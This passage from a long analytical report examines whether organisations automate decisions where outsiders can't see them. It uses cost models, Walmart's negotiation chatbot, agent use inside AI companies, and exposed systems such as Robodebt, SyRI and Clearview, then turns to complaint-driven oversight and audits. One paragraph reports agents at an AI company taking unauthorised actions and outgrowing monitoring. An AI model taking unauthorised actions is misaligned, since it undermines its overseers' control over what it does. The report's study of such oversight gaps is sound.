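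So agents get more freedom where the public can't see them, as the weak-scrutiny claim predicts, but these are also places where colleagues can catch mistakes. A study that recorded only how visible each system was would mix up the two influences. The deployment rule can show how large the confusion might be. Suppose an employee looks through the software's decisions after it has acted, at a cost of k per decision, and reverses a share c of the mistakes before they do any harm. Automation then pays when

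b > k + e(1 − c)(h + s × r)

As before, b is the saving per decision, e the error rate, h the direct cost of a mistake, s the chance that a mistake becomes public and r the cost of the publicity. This example uses the original invented figures, in which software saves $2 per decision. It also assumes that checking costs 50 cents per decision and catches 80% of mistakes, but that only the hidden field has staff to do it.

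| | Average cost of a mistake, before checking | Share of mistakes caught | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden field, no checking | $21 | none | 9.5% |
| Hidden field, with checking | $21 | 80% | 36% |
| Watched field, no checking | $120 | none | 1.7% |

If error rates halve every year, the hidden field now starts about 4.4 years before the watched field, instead of 2.5. Low visibility accounts for 2.5 of those years and the employee for the other 1.9. A researcher who left out internal supervision would attribute all 4.4 years to low visibility.

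The effects of public scrutiny and supervision are harder to separate in real organisations, because public scrutiny can lead organisations to supervise their systems more closely to protect their reputations. A researcher would need to record who checks a system and when, as well as who can see it, and ideally follow the same system as either scrutiny or supervision changes.

The effects on jobs may be hard to see too. In interviews with economists for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. A thousand layoffs would probably make the local news, but a company that never advertises those jobs attracts much less attention, even if software ends up doing just as much of the work.

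### What banks told their regulators

Finance is one of the fields where the weak-scrutiny claim should hold best, and a 2024 survey allows a direct check. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which together regulate most of the British financial industry, asked firms how they used AI. Nearly 120 replied, and 75% of them were already using it. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Some of the others made a range of decisions alone and referred critical or ambiguous ones to a person.

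British finance, then, used plenty of AI with limited autonomy and very little with full autonomy. Firms rated 62% of the uses as low in importance to the business and 16% as high. Optimising internal processes was one of the most common purposes, and much of this AI was therefore in work that customers would not notice. If low visibility were enough to produce full autonomy, the fully autonomous share should have been well above 2%.

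The 2% figure has several limitations. The survey counted uses, so a fraud system that screens millions of payments had the same weight as a small tool for sorting email. It covered only AI, so it left out the ordinary software that a bank may have used for decades to match and settle payments without anyone approving each one. Firms were answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to stress human control. The survey also took place before agents were common in offices, so the share may have risen since.

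The replies also raise doubts about how well people controlled these systems. Of the firms, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and a third of the uses came from outside suppliers. An employee who reviews a system's decisions without understanding how it reached them may catch obvious mistakes but miss subtle ones. Regulators could learn about these limits by sending firms a questionnaire, but customers had no comparable way to ask.

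Elsewhere, agents have begun to handle money with less supervision. Claude rated one group of similar actions in Anthropic's sample, trading cryptocurrency for profit, 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest scores. Its risk score was only 2.2. But Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or part of a test, which is a serious gap in a record of what agents do with money.

### Haggling with a chatbot

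Large companies buy from thousands of suppliers but negotiate seriously with only the biggest. Smaller ones, such as firms that clean offices or repair shopping trolleys, often get standard terms because a buyer's time would cost more than better terms could save. Walmart used software from Pactum to bargain with some of these smaller suppliers.

Before a negotiation of this kind, the buyer's staff decide which terms are negotiable, how much each is worth, and the limits on what the chatbot may agree to for each. The chatbot then invites the supplier to negotiate, asks about the supplier's priorities, and suggests combinations of terms within those limits. Suppose a retailer pays a cleaning firm $100,000 a year, pays each bill after 15 days, and can end the contract without notice.

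The retailer values a 1% discount at $1,000 a year. If it can borrow at 6%, keeping its money for another 30 days is worth about $493 ($100,000 × 0.06 × 30/365). Its staff estimate that each 30 days of notice it had to give the cleaners would cost it about $200. They tell the software to accept any deal worth at least $750.

| Offer | Discount | Payment after | Notice | Yearly value to the retailer |
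|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's first offer | 2% | 45 days | 30 days | $2,293 |
| Cleaning firm's reply | None | 15 days | 60 days | −$400 |
| Chatbot's second offer | 1.5% | 15 days | 60 days | $1,100 |

The cleaning firm pays wages every fortnight and can't wait 45 days for its money, so it rejects the first offer. The chatbot infers that prompt payment matters more to the firm than to the retailer, so it agrees to pay sooner and keeps most of the discount. The firm accepts because two months' notice makes it easier to plan. A human buyer paid $60 an hour who needed 20 hours to reach the same deal would have cost the retailer $1,200 to gain $1,100.

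Walmart's first trial, in Canada in 2021, involved 89 suppliers. Remko van Hoek and three co-authors, including a Walmart executive, described the results in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. Walmart had hoped to reach agreement with 20% of the suppliers but did so with 64%, in an average of 11 days, and saved 1.5% on the spending involved. After extending the system to other countries, it reported agreements with 68% of the suppliers it approached and average savings of 3%. These figures come from Walmart and don't show whether the suppliers were better off.

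Walmart's choice to automate negotiations with suppliers can be explained without any desire to avoid attention. Errors cost little, because the decisions were small and staff had set limits on how badly any of them could go. The chatbot was also a cheap way to do neglected work, since in many cases nobody had been negotiating. Shoppers would have had no idea that this was going on, which makes procurement look like a good example of early automation in a hidden field, but every supplier knew that it was dealing with a chatbot, and about a third did not reach a deal.

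Amazon automated more of its buying, and did so earlier. Its retail managers used to forecast demand, decide how much stock to order and bargain with brands. During the 2010s the company moved much of this work to software under an initiative called "hands off the wheel", which Bloomberg described in 2018 after speaking to former employees. A forecast for toothpaste is easy to check against sales a few weeks later, and Amazon can usually sell any surplus at a discount. Customers see only the price and delivery date, not how the stock was ordered.

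### Governments as buyers

Public purchasing is usually as dull as corporate purchasing, but it uses taxpayers' money and losing bidders can sue. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, used AI to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. A programmer instructed a language model to label contracts "munchable" if the department did not need them. In June 2025 ProPublica, which had obtained the code, reported that the model had flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

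The software gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It also put the value of more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, which would make the system decision support. ProPublica found that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts had been cancelled, but this does not show that the software was the reason. By then, few parts of the American government were attracting more attention than the team. It was also under great political pressure to cut spending quickly, which explains its use of a crude tool at least as well as a lack of scrutiny does.

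Albania's government sought publicity for its procurement software. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant depicted as a woman in traditional dress, as a minister who would take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. He gave few details about human oversight. The announcement is poor evidence of when software started awarding contracts, but it does show that publicity can be part of the appeal of automating procurement. As with welfare in Indiana, distrust of officials gave politicians a reason to promote software as a way to prevent dishonesty.

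### Inside the AI companies

The companies that make AI agents use them more intensively than almost anyone else, and can use models that the public doesn't have yet. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, uses OpenAI's records to study Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, and it had largely replaced ChatGPT for work there. In June 2026 the median researcher at the company generated more than 50 times as much text and code with the two products as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. The total number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, but adoption outside OpenAI was still lower and more uneven.

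*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. For someone with a 40-hour week, that is 240 hours of work to keep track of, not counting agents that run in the background. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to help monitor the agents, so part of the supervision now depends on software too.

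Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic occurred because an agent was waiting for a person. This suggests that staff remain involved, but it also gives the company a reason to remove some of the points at which agents have to wait. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times staff intervened in a session with Anthropic's programming agent had already fallen from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The work was equally hidden from the public throughout, so better software is a more likely cause of the fall than any change in visibility.

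It is less clear how much of the research itself the agents control. Anthropic calculated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). What that figure means depends on how the company defines "leads" and how important the tasks are. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

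Weak scrutiny may have helped agents spread so quickly in AI companies. Waymo needed a regulator's permission to expand its taxi service, and Nolla Health needed a state's approval to prescribe acne cream, but an AI company can usually give an agent more control over the company's code without outside permission. However, almost any other explanation would also predict that AI companies would use agents early. They get new models first, their staff know how to use them, and much of their work is programming, where tests quickly reveal many mistakes. Anthropic calls it an open question whether other fields will adopt agents as software engineering has, and says trust could grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance because of the effort needed to check an agent's work.

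Supervision did not always keep up with the use of agents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving unauthorised actions by its agents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for a time, some of its own tests and training. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reported the company's admission that its internal use of agents had outgrown "traditional access and monitoring approaches". This hidden use was weakly supervised, at least for a while, and outsiders learned of the pauses because the company chose to describe them.

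### What outsiders can find out

Politicians and newspapers discuss AI companies constantly, yet hardly anyone outside them can watch an agent run an experiment. That attention has led to more disclosure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures for all three and said it planned to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

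Voluntary figures have a weakness, since a company can choose what to measure and when to stop. A firm that sells agents also benefits from reports that its own staff can't work without them, so its figures could overstate autonomy. A bank replying to its regulator, by contrast, may be tempted to understate it.

Evaluators with access to a company can correct some of this. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, spent from August to October 2026 examining how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Newspaper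 readers who had seen only the 26% figure might have thought AI was doing much more of the research by itself.

Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative was redacted. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and indicate where redactions affected them. Anthropic explained that the details might help other AI developers move faster. This reason is plausible, and similar to Bank of America's probable reason for keeping its cheque-processing computer confidential in the 1950s, but readers cannot check whether it applies to each passage that Anthropic removed.

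## What happens when a hidden system is exposed

If organisations hand decisions to software early because few outsiders are watching, we would expect them to slow down, change the system or switch it off once it becomes widely known. Comparing a system before and after exposure tests this more closely than comparing cheque processing with cash machines, because the organisation and its task stay much the same while public attention rises, sometimes within days.

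Under the deployment rule, whether an operator should withdraw an exposed system depends on the system's current error rate. In the original invented example, the tolerable error rate was 9.5% in the hidden field and 1.7% in the watched one. If a leak moves a system with a 5% error rate from the hidden field to the watched one, automation is no longer worthwhile and the operator should put people back in charge. If the rate has already fallen to 1%, the operator should keep the system, even though obscurity let it start years earlier. The cost of rehiring staff could also keep a system running at a 3% error rate, which is above the watched field's limit. A system's survival after exposure is therefore only weak evidence that obscurity never affected its deployment.

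Withdrawal can mislead as well. An agency might drop a system because a court ordered it to, because a new government disliked it, or because it never worked. A similar agency that escaped exposure would help to separate these causes from publicity. Say software settles 80% of cases at two agencies without a person's approval. A newspaper exposes one of them, and a year later its share is 30%, while the other agency's has fallen to 60%. The estimate is then

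effect of exposure = (30 − 80) − (60 − 80) = −30 percentage points

The other 20 points of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Wu and Meyer compared Indiana's counties in this way, but the best-known exposed systems have no obvious similar system to compare them with, so researchers have to check the other possible causes one by one.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for deciding which welfare recipients owed the government money. It compared the income people had reported with tax office data, and sent debt notices to those who seemed to have been overpaid. Its main flaw was "income averaging". Benefits depended on earnings each fortnight, but the tax data often covered a whole year, so the scheme assumed people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

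In a hypothetical case, a student has no work for half the year and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other half and claims nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in a fortnight, so she is entitled to everything she received. But averaging spreads her $26,000 of wages over the whole year, at $1,000 a fortnight. That income would have cut her benefit by $450 a fortnight, so she appears to owe $5,850 for the 13 fortnights she received it.

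The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023).

Robodebt escaped wide attention for about a year and a half, although anyone who received a notice knew about it at once. Victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers raised concerns. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under "heavy public criticism", according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, but the government kept it going for almost three more years.

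In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action, in a deal worth A$1.2 billion, and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. The same parties had governed throughout, so a change of government cannot explain why the scheme ended. The court case explains it much better than the publicity does, because the government had been keeping the money people paid on wrong debts, and after the case it had to give that money back.

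A new government elected in 2022 set up the Royal Commission. The commission's report in July 2023 made 57 recommendations, including one to create a body with the power to monitor automated decisions (The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*). A sealed chapter recommended investigations of individuals. It became public nearly two and a half years later, after those investigations had finished (Canberra Daily's *Revealed*).

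### SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, helped Dutch officials decide whom to investigate for benefit and tax fraud. The ministry linked records from several agencies, such as those on work, housing, property and benefits. A model then gave each person points for warning signs, with more points for rarer signs, and flagged those who passed a cut-off. One sign officials described was renting several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood while registering many vehicles in a short time. SyRI was decision support, because investigators decided what to do about each flag.

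The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), shows that the method was in use long before a law authorised it. In 2005 a project called Waterproof compared welfare claimants' declared living arrangements with their water consumption in 65 municipalities. Between 2008 and 2014, 22 anti-fraud projects used SyRI or its precursors. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis in 2014, so its existence was public, but the risk model stayed secret and nobody had to tell people that the system had flagged them. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

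After about ten years of such projects, a coalition of civil society groups and two individuals sued the state in March 2018. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says pressure from the lawsuit led Rotterdam and several other municipalities to stop using SyRI in 2019. As a claimant, it has a reason to credit the lawsuit. The municipalities may instead have stopped using SyRI because it did not work, since DutchNews.nl (2019) noted that it was unclear whether the system had found any fraud in four other areas.

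In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life. It accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link records, and did not require proof that SyRI was effective. But it objected that nobody outside the government, including the judges, could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The state did not appeal.

In 2022, *The Algorithm Addiction*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, revealed that an alliance of government agencies called the LSI was still profiling dozens of low-income neighbourhoods after SyRI appeared to have ended. The LSI's lists of risk indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. Lighthouse Reports called the profiling a slightly adapted SyRI.

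Ministers disagreed in a January 2023 letter, published in *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (2023), a series of papers on fraud from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. They wrote that SyRI had pooled agencies' data to search for suspects, whereas in LSI projects each agency brought its own list of suspicious addresses and officials discussed those that concerned at least two agencies. They called this human work rather than an automated process. But they admitted that a risk score from the benefits agency's model had helped to select addresses until mid-July 2020, five months after the ruling. Lighthouse identified this as the model from the childcare benefits scandal, in which officials falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal led the government to resign in January 2021.

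The neighbourhood projects ended slowly. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer that they would start no new ones but that those already running would continue, although Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* says the government announced a halt to all of them in November 2023. In May 2025 the minister told the Tweede Kamer that the alliance was dropping the neighbourhood approach, which no longer had enough support among its members. The alliance also changed its name to LSN because the old one had the wrong associations. It now plans projects around themes and has been exploring one on migrant workers.

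The more manual version of the work continued for up to five years after SyRI ended, and the same agencies still cooperate under a new name. Because of the childcare scandal, it is hard to say how much of the later change was due to SyRI's exposure. A data-sharing law that took effect in March 2025 covers four other partnerships, which deal with organised crime and complex care cases, so it does not revive SyRI (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024).

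### The visa traffic lights

Britain's Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated every entry visa application red, amber or green for risk. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reports that the tool had been in use since at least 2015. Officials still decided each application, but Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) argues that the rating encouraged them to look for reasons to confirm it. Monckton's barristers represented the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), which brought the legal challenge with the digital rights group Foxglove.

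The tool had been running for about five years when the lawsuit brought it wide press coverage. The claimants argued that its use of nationality was discriminatory under the Equality Act and that the tool was irrational under common law. On 3 August 2020 the Home Office wrote that it would stop using the tool, and it stopped four days later, before any court had ruled.

Nobody can separate the effects of the lawsuit and the press coverage on this withdrawal, because they came at the same time. The case looks like the best evidence for the power of publicity, since neither a court order nor a new government can explain it. But a department that expects to lose in court has good reason to give in early, even with little press coverage.

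The Home Office also kept sorting applications. It rejected the claim of discrimination but promised to redesign the process by 30 October 2020. HuffPost UK reported that, until then, the department would sort the overwhelming majority of applications by facts about the individual, such as previous travel, and leave out nationality. The lawsuit removed the most disputed input and won a promise to publish assessments of any new system's effects on equality and privacy, but it did not return all the sorting to human judgement.

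### Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells face recognition to police. An officer uploads a photograph, and the software searches billions of images the company has copied from the internet, then links to the pages where similar faces appear. The officer decides whether the match is right and what to do about it, so the software is also decision support.

Police had been using Clearview for a year or two when *The New York Times* revealed its work in January 2020. IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021) summarises the finding that more than 7,000 people at 1,803 American agencies had run searches, often without their leaders' knowledge. Both internal supervision and public scrutiny were therefore weak.

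Use of Clearview's software grew after the exposure. By 2023 at least 2,400 agencies were using it, according to Gizmodo's *Cops Used Creepy Clearview AI a Million Times, CEO Says*, though BuzzFeed may have counted agencies differently. Clearview told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches, a figure the police had not confirmed (BBC's *Clearview AI used nearly 1m times by US police*). About a year later the company said searches had doubled to 2 million and its database had reached 50 billion images (The Record's *Law enforcement searches of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year*). If those are running totals, police ran about as many searches in that year as in all previous years. Clearview benefits from looking popular, which is a reason for some caution about the exact numbers.

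Regulators in Europe and Australia repeatedly fined Clearview millions of dollars for privacy breaches, and some American police departments banned its use. But the foreign regulators had no power over American police, so other departments could keep buying the product, and more of them may even have learned about it from the publicity.

American agencies were still using Clearview AI in 2026. In July Techdirt's *Clearview stories* described Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) as "throwing money at Clearview AI". ICE's budget for 2025 was $28.7 billion, nearly triple the year before (Techdirt's *ICE Is Going On A Surveillance Shopping Spree*, 2026), so rising budgets could hide a small deterrent effect of publicity. In September *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reported that the Bureau of Indian Affairs had already been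 using Clearview for months when it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations, which shows that new uses could still be hard to see six years after Clearview became well known.

### Counting the outcomes

| System | Time in use before wide exposure | Main pressure for change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About a year and a half | Federal Court case, 2019 | Ended |
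| SyRI | About ten years, including precursors | District court ruling, 2020 | Replaced by more manual profiling, which the alliance dropped in 2025 |
| UK visa tool | About five years | Lawsuit, 2020 | Replaced |
| Clearview AI | A year or two | Foreign fines and some local bans | Continued and grew |

Project Maven moved to another supplier when Google withdrew, but none of the systems in the table changed supplier. Share trading stayed automated after the Flash Crash, under new rules. Adding either case to the table would make exposure look less powerful.

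Exposure appears to have led an agency to end or replace the system in three of the four cases, but the cases are too few and too far from a random sample to show how often this happens. Even if they had been drawn at random from all exposed systems, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 19% to 99%. Lawyers prefer cases they can win, and reporters return to stories with many victims. A system that appeared in one local newspaper and carried on as before is unlikely to become a famous case. Some agencies may also drop a system as soon as a reporter calls, before there is any scandal to study.

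The outcomes are uncertain. The announcements about Robodebt and the visa tool described what the agencies would stop doing but did not rule out other automated checks. The coding of an outcome can also change substantially when the case is reviewed later, as it did for SyRI.

Even four cases are enough to show that publicity doesn't reliably end a system. Robodebt survived almost three years of criticism, and Clearview grew after it was exposed. In the three cases where an agency gave something up, it faced a court that could force it to. This fits the claim about weak scrutiny better than the claim about low visibility. If fear of bad publicity had been the main restraint on officials, Robodebt should have stopped in early 2017.

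Governments used all four systems, so these cases provide little evidence about company back offices, where outsiders may have no constitution or human rights treaty to rely on. All except Robodebt left the formal decision to a person, so the cases are better evidence about whether officials keep using software than about how much autonomy they give it.

### When a scandal leaves rules behind

Exposing one system can also change the rules for systems that nobody has exposed yet. Culpepper and Lee have studied when corporate scandals lead to such changes, using surveys of nearly 70,000 people. In their experiments in six countries, people who read real news reports about a scandal became more supportive of regulating companies than people who did not. Lee told Grossmann he had expected stories about individual victims to be especially persuasive, but they mostly worked no better than a plain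 account of what the company had done.

Public anger leads to new laws more easily when legislators already have a bill to work on. When Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how American and British intelligence agencies obtained data from technology companies, the European Parliament was debating a privacy law that company lobbyists had been weakening. Politicians responded to the anger by making the law one of the strictest in the world. In the United States, the Obama administration had no bill ready. Companies helped to weaken the one it eventually produced, and that bill failed.

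Somebody also has to keep pushing after the public anger subsides. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered signatures to put a privacy law to a vote in California. After news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data, state legislators passed their own privacy law in 2018 to head off his proposal, partly because they could amend their own law later. Companies soon tried to weaken it. In 2020 Mactaggart put a new version to voters, which legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and it passed with about 56% of the vote.

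Scandals often fail to produce rules. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Democrats and Republicans agreed that its founder was guilty of fraud, but left-leaning media blamed weak regulation and right-leaning media blamed his character, so no common demand emerged. Lawmakers can also weaken rules after passing them. Congress tightened bank regulation in 2010 after the financial crisis, then in 2018 exempted some medium-sized banks from parts of it. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. Lee concedes that the average effect across all scandals might be small. He and Culpepper study the exceptions to learn what makes reform possible.

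Culpepper and Lee's findings apply to Robodebt, SyRI and the visa tool only with caution, because those were government systems. They expect corporate scandals to unite people more than political ones, since voters rarely associate a company with a party but readily excuse their own side's politicians. In Australia, for instance, the party that had been in opposition while Robodebt ran made the inquiry an election promise.

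A more pessimistic view is that technology seldom holds public attention long enough for lawmakers to act. Daniel Stone spoke to nearly 100 politicians in several countries and found that they agreed on the need for transparency about AI but hesitated without clear public pressure. In *The Public Doesn’t Care About Your Tech Policy, And That’s A Problem* (Stone, 2024), he notes that fewer than 0.5% of Americans named the effects of new technology as the country's most important problem. The number of organisations lobbying Congress on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 462 in 2024, and companies can keep lobbying long after a scandal has left the news.

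Lawsuits depend less on public attention. The SyRI claimants relied on a decades-old human rights treaty, so they did not need voters to stay angry for the two years the case took. But the ruling struck down one law, and officials could argue that the ruling did not cover their next method.

Exposure may also change officials' habits without any new rule. In the Tweede Kamer's *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (2026), a policy paper from April, Dutch ministers compared welfare enforcement to a pendulum that one incident pushes towards leniency and the next towards severity. They wrote that officials in a considerable number of municipalities now impose no fines at all, for fear of making a mistake. The caution that followed the Dutch scandals could fade quickly if the next scandal is about benefit fraud.

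## Oversight where few people complain

Under Robodebt, the Australian government sent a notice to everyone it accused of owing money, so complaints began early, although it ignored them for years. Dutch officials did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so an overseer who waited for complaints would have received very few.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for legislators to supervise officials. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work without waiting for a complaint. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to find out what an agency is doing and to complain about it, and they step in when someone does. The paper answered critics who thought the US Congress neglected oversight because they saw it do so little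 inspecting.

They favored alarms largely because alarms save legislators time. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time reviewing work that has nothing wrong with it and still miss problems outside their sample. With alarms, the people affected do most of the searching. Complaints also help when a law is vague, because legislators have to decide what they meant when they face a specific grievance. In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, Bawn (1994) adds that the prospect of an alarm can deter some misconduct, and that Congress can make complaining easier for groups it wants to help.

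Complaints can mislead legislators even when the people complaining know what has happened to them. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, compare three ways legislators can learn about an agency. They can monitor it directly, but that takes time they hoped to save by delegating the work. They can ask the agency itself, which knows the most but may be reluctant to share what it knows. Or they can rely on an informed outsider, which saves them the effort, but the outsider may mislead them for selfish reasons, so they need to know something about the outsider's motives.

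*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews research on such motives. The economist Canice Prendergast pointed out that people complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. An agency that worries only about complaints therefore has a reason to approve too many applications. Some people also complain too often. Research on American courts suggests that a judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the higher court stops paying attention.

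People can't complain about an automated decision if they don't know it was made. When an advertising system never shows someone a job vacancy, that person doesn't know there is anything to object to. Cigna's patients knew that the insurer had refused their claims, but not how quickly its doctors had signed the refusals. Knowing this might have persuaded more of them to appeal.

Oversight through complaints also depends on how organised the affected people are. Bawn distinguishes organised groups, which have the expertise to understand what a regulator's proposal would do, from unorganised people, who must spend effort finding out. Companies that lose a government contract can usually pay a lawyer to examine the decision, but welfare claimants seldom can, so complaints are likely to reveal more about automated procurement than about automated benefits.

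### A million decisions

Suppose two systems each make a million decisions a year and get 2% of them wrong. One sends people a letter explaining each decision, and 5% of the people affected by its errors complain. The other runs where people don't see it, and 0.05% of those affected complain.

| | Sends letters | Works out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Complaints from people wronged | 1,000 | 10 |
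| Errors expected in a random audit of 500 decisions | 10 | 10 |

The two systems are equally inaccurate, but the first looks a hundred times worse when judged by complaints. The audit rates them the same because an inspector draws the decisions at random, whether or not anyone has noticed a mistake in them. It also counts mistakes in people's favour, which they tend not to complain about.

Some people also complain about correct decisions. If 0.1% of the 980,000 people whom the first system treated correctly do so, they add 980 complaints. That is nearly half of the total, and someone still has to read every complaint.

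A sample of 500 decisions gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is 2%, an inspector would usually find between 4 and 16 errors, which correspond to rates of 0.8% and 3.2%. A sample this size can distinguish a 2% error rate from 10%, but not from 3%. Estimating a 2% rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 decisions.

Random audits are also poor at finding rare disasters. If 100 out of a million decisions are catastrophically wrong, a random audit of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including even one of them. If all 100 are among 20,000 decisions that the operator can identify in advance as high-stakes, drawing the 500 from that group raises the chance to about 92%. Inspectors therefore need to know where serious mistakes are likely, and past complaints are one way to find out.

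An audit directly helps few victims. It identifies about ten of the 20,000 people wronged by each system, while the complaints about the first system identify 1,000 people whose cases can be corrected. To help the rest, the inspector has to find the cause of the errors and make the operator review its files.

Audits can also affect whether an operator decides to automate. In the original invented example, a mistake cost the operator an average of $21 in a field with little scrutiny and $120 in a closely watched one. A regulator could close that $99 gap by fining the operator for each mistake an audit finds. But the audit finds only one mistake in 2,000, so each fine would have to be $198,000. Charging the operator $99 for each of the estimated 20,000 mistakes, or $1.98 million in all, would be easier to justify.

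With that charge, the operator could tolerate an error rate of only 1.7%, so a system that gets 2% of its decisions wrong would no longer be worthwhile. Medicare's auditors already use samples to estimate how much a health care provider has overcharged in total. But the charge would be as uncertain as the estimate from the sample. Finding 4 errors would imply a bill of about $0.8 million, and finding 16 would imply $3.2 million, so a regulator that wanted to impose such charges would need larger samples.

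### What the public registers contain

Inspectors can only draw a sample from a system they know about. Public registers are meant to make such systems known, but they depend on information from the organisation itself, a source that Lupia and McCubbins considered well informed but reluctant.

| Register | Entries | Main exemptions | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI inventory | 3,611 for 2025 | Defence Department, intelligence agencies and national security systems; private firms and local police are outside its scope | Required by statute |
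| UK algorithmic transparency records | 33 in January 2025 | National security; police forces and private firms need not publish | Government policy, mandatory for central departments |
| EU AI Act database | Too new for a useful count | Defence and national security; policing and migration entries are not public; private users need not register | EU law, with registration originally due from August 2026 |

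The American inventory is the most informative of the three. It lists 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, apparently because Brookings started from a higher figure for 2024. Some of the growth reflects fuller reporting. NASA alone listed 425 uses, an increase of roughly 2,260%. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that the overall growth probably came from both greater use of AI and better reporting, and also from NASA.

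The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not let an agency withhold an AI use to prevent embarrassment or just because the public never deals with it. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. For the agencies it covers, the guidance directly addresses the worry that agencies automate where the public isn't watching.

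Several of the systems discussed so far would still be missing from the inventory or hard to find in it. Project Maven belongs to the Defence Department, which does not have to submit an inventory. Agencies can report twenty common uses collectively, including generating code and managing cybersecurity, unless a particular use is high-impact. An agency whose programmers rely heavily on AI agents might therefore disclose little more than that it generates code with AI. Brookings notes that the inventory also omits AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, the team that looked for veterans' contracts to cancel.

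Brookings counted 170 AI uses that support federal law enforcement at the Department of Justice and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security. These agencies must decide for themselves which uses are "high-impact" and need additional safeguards. That category has narrowed from AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, under the comparable 2024 category, to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for one in 2025.

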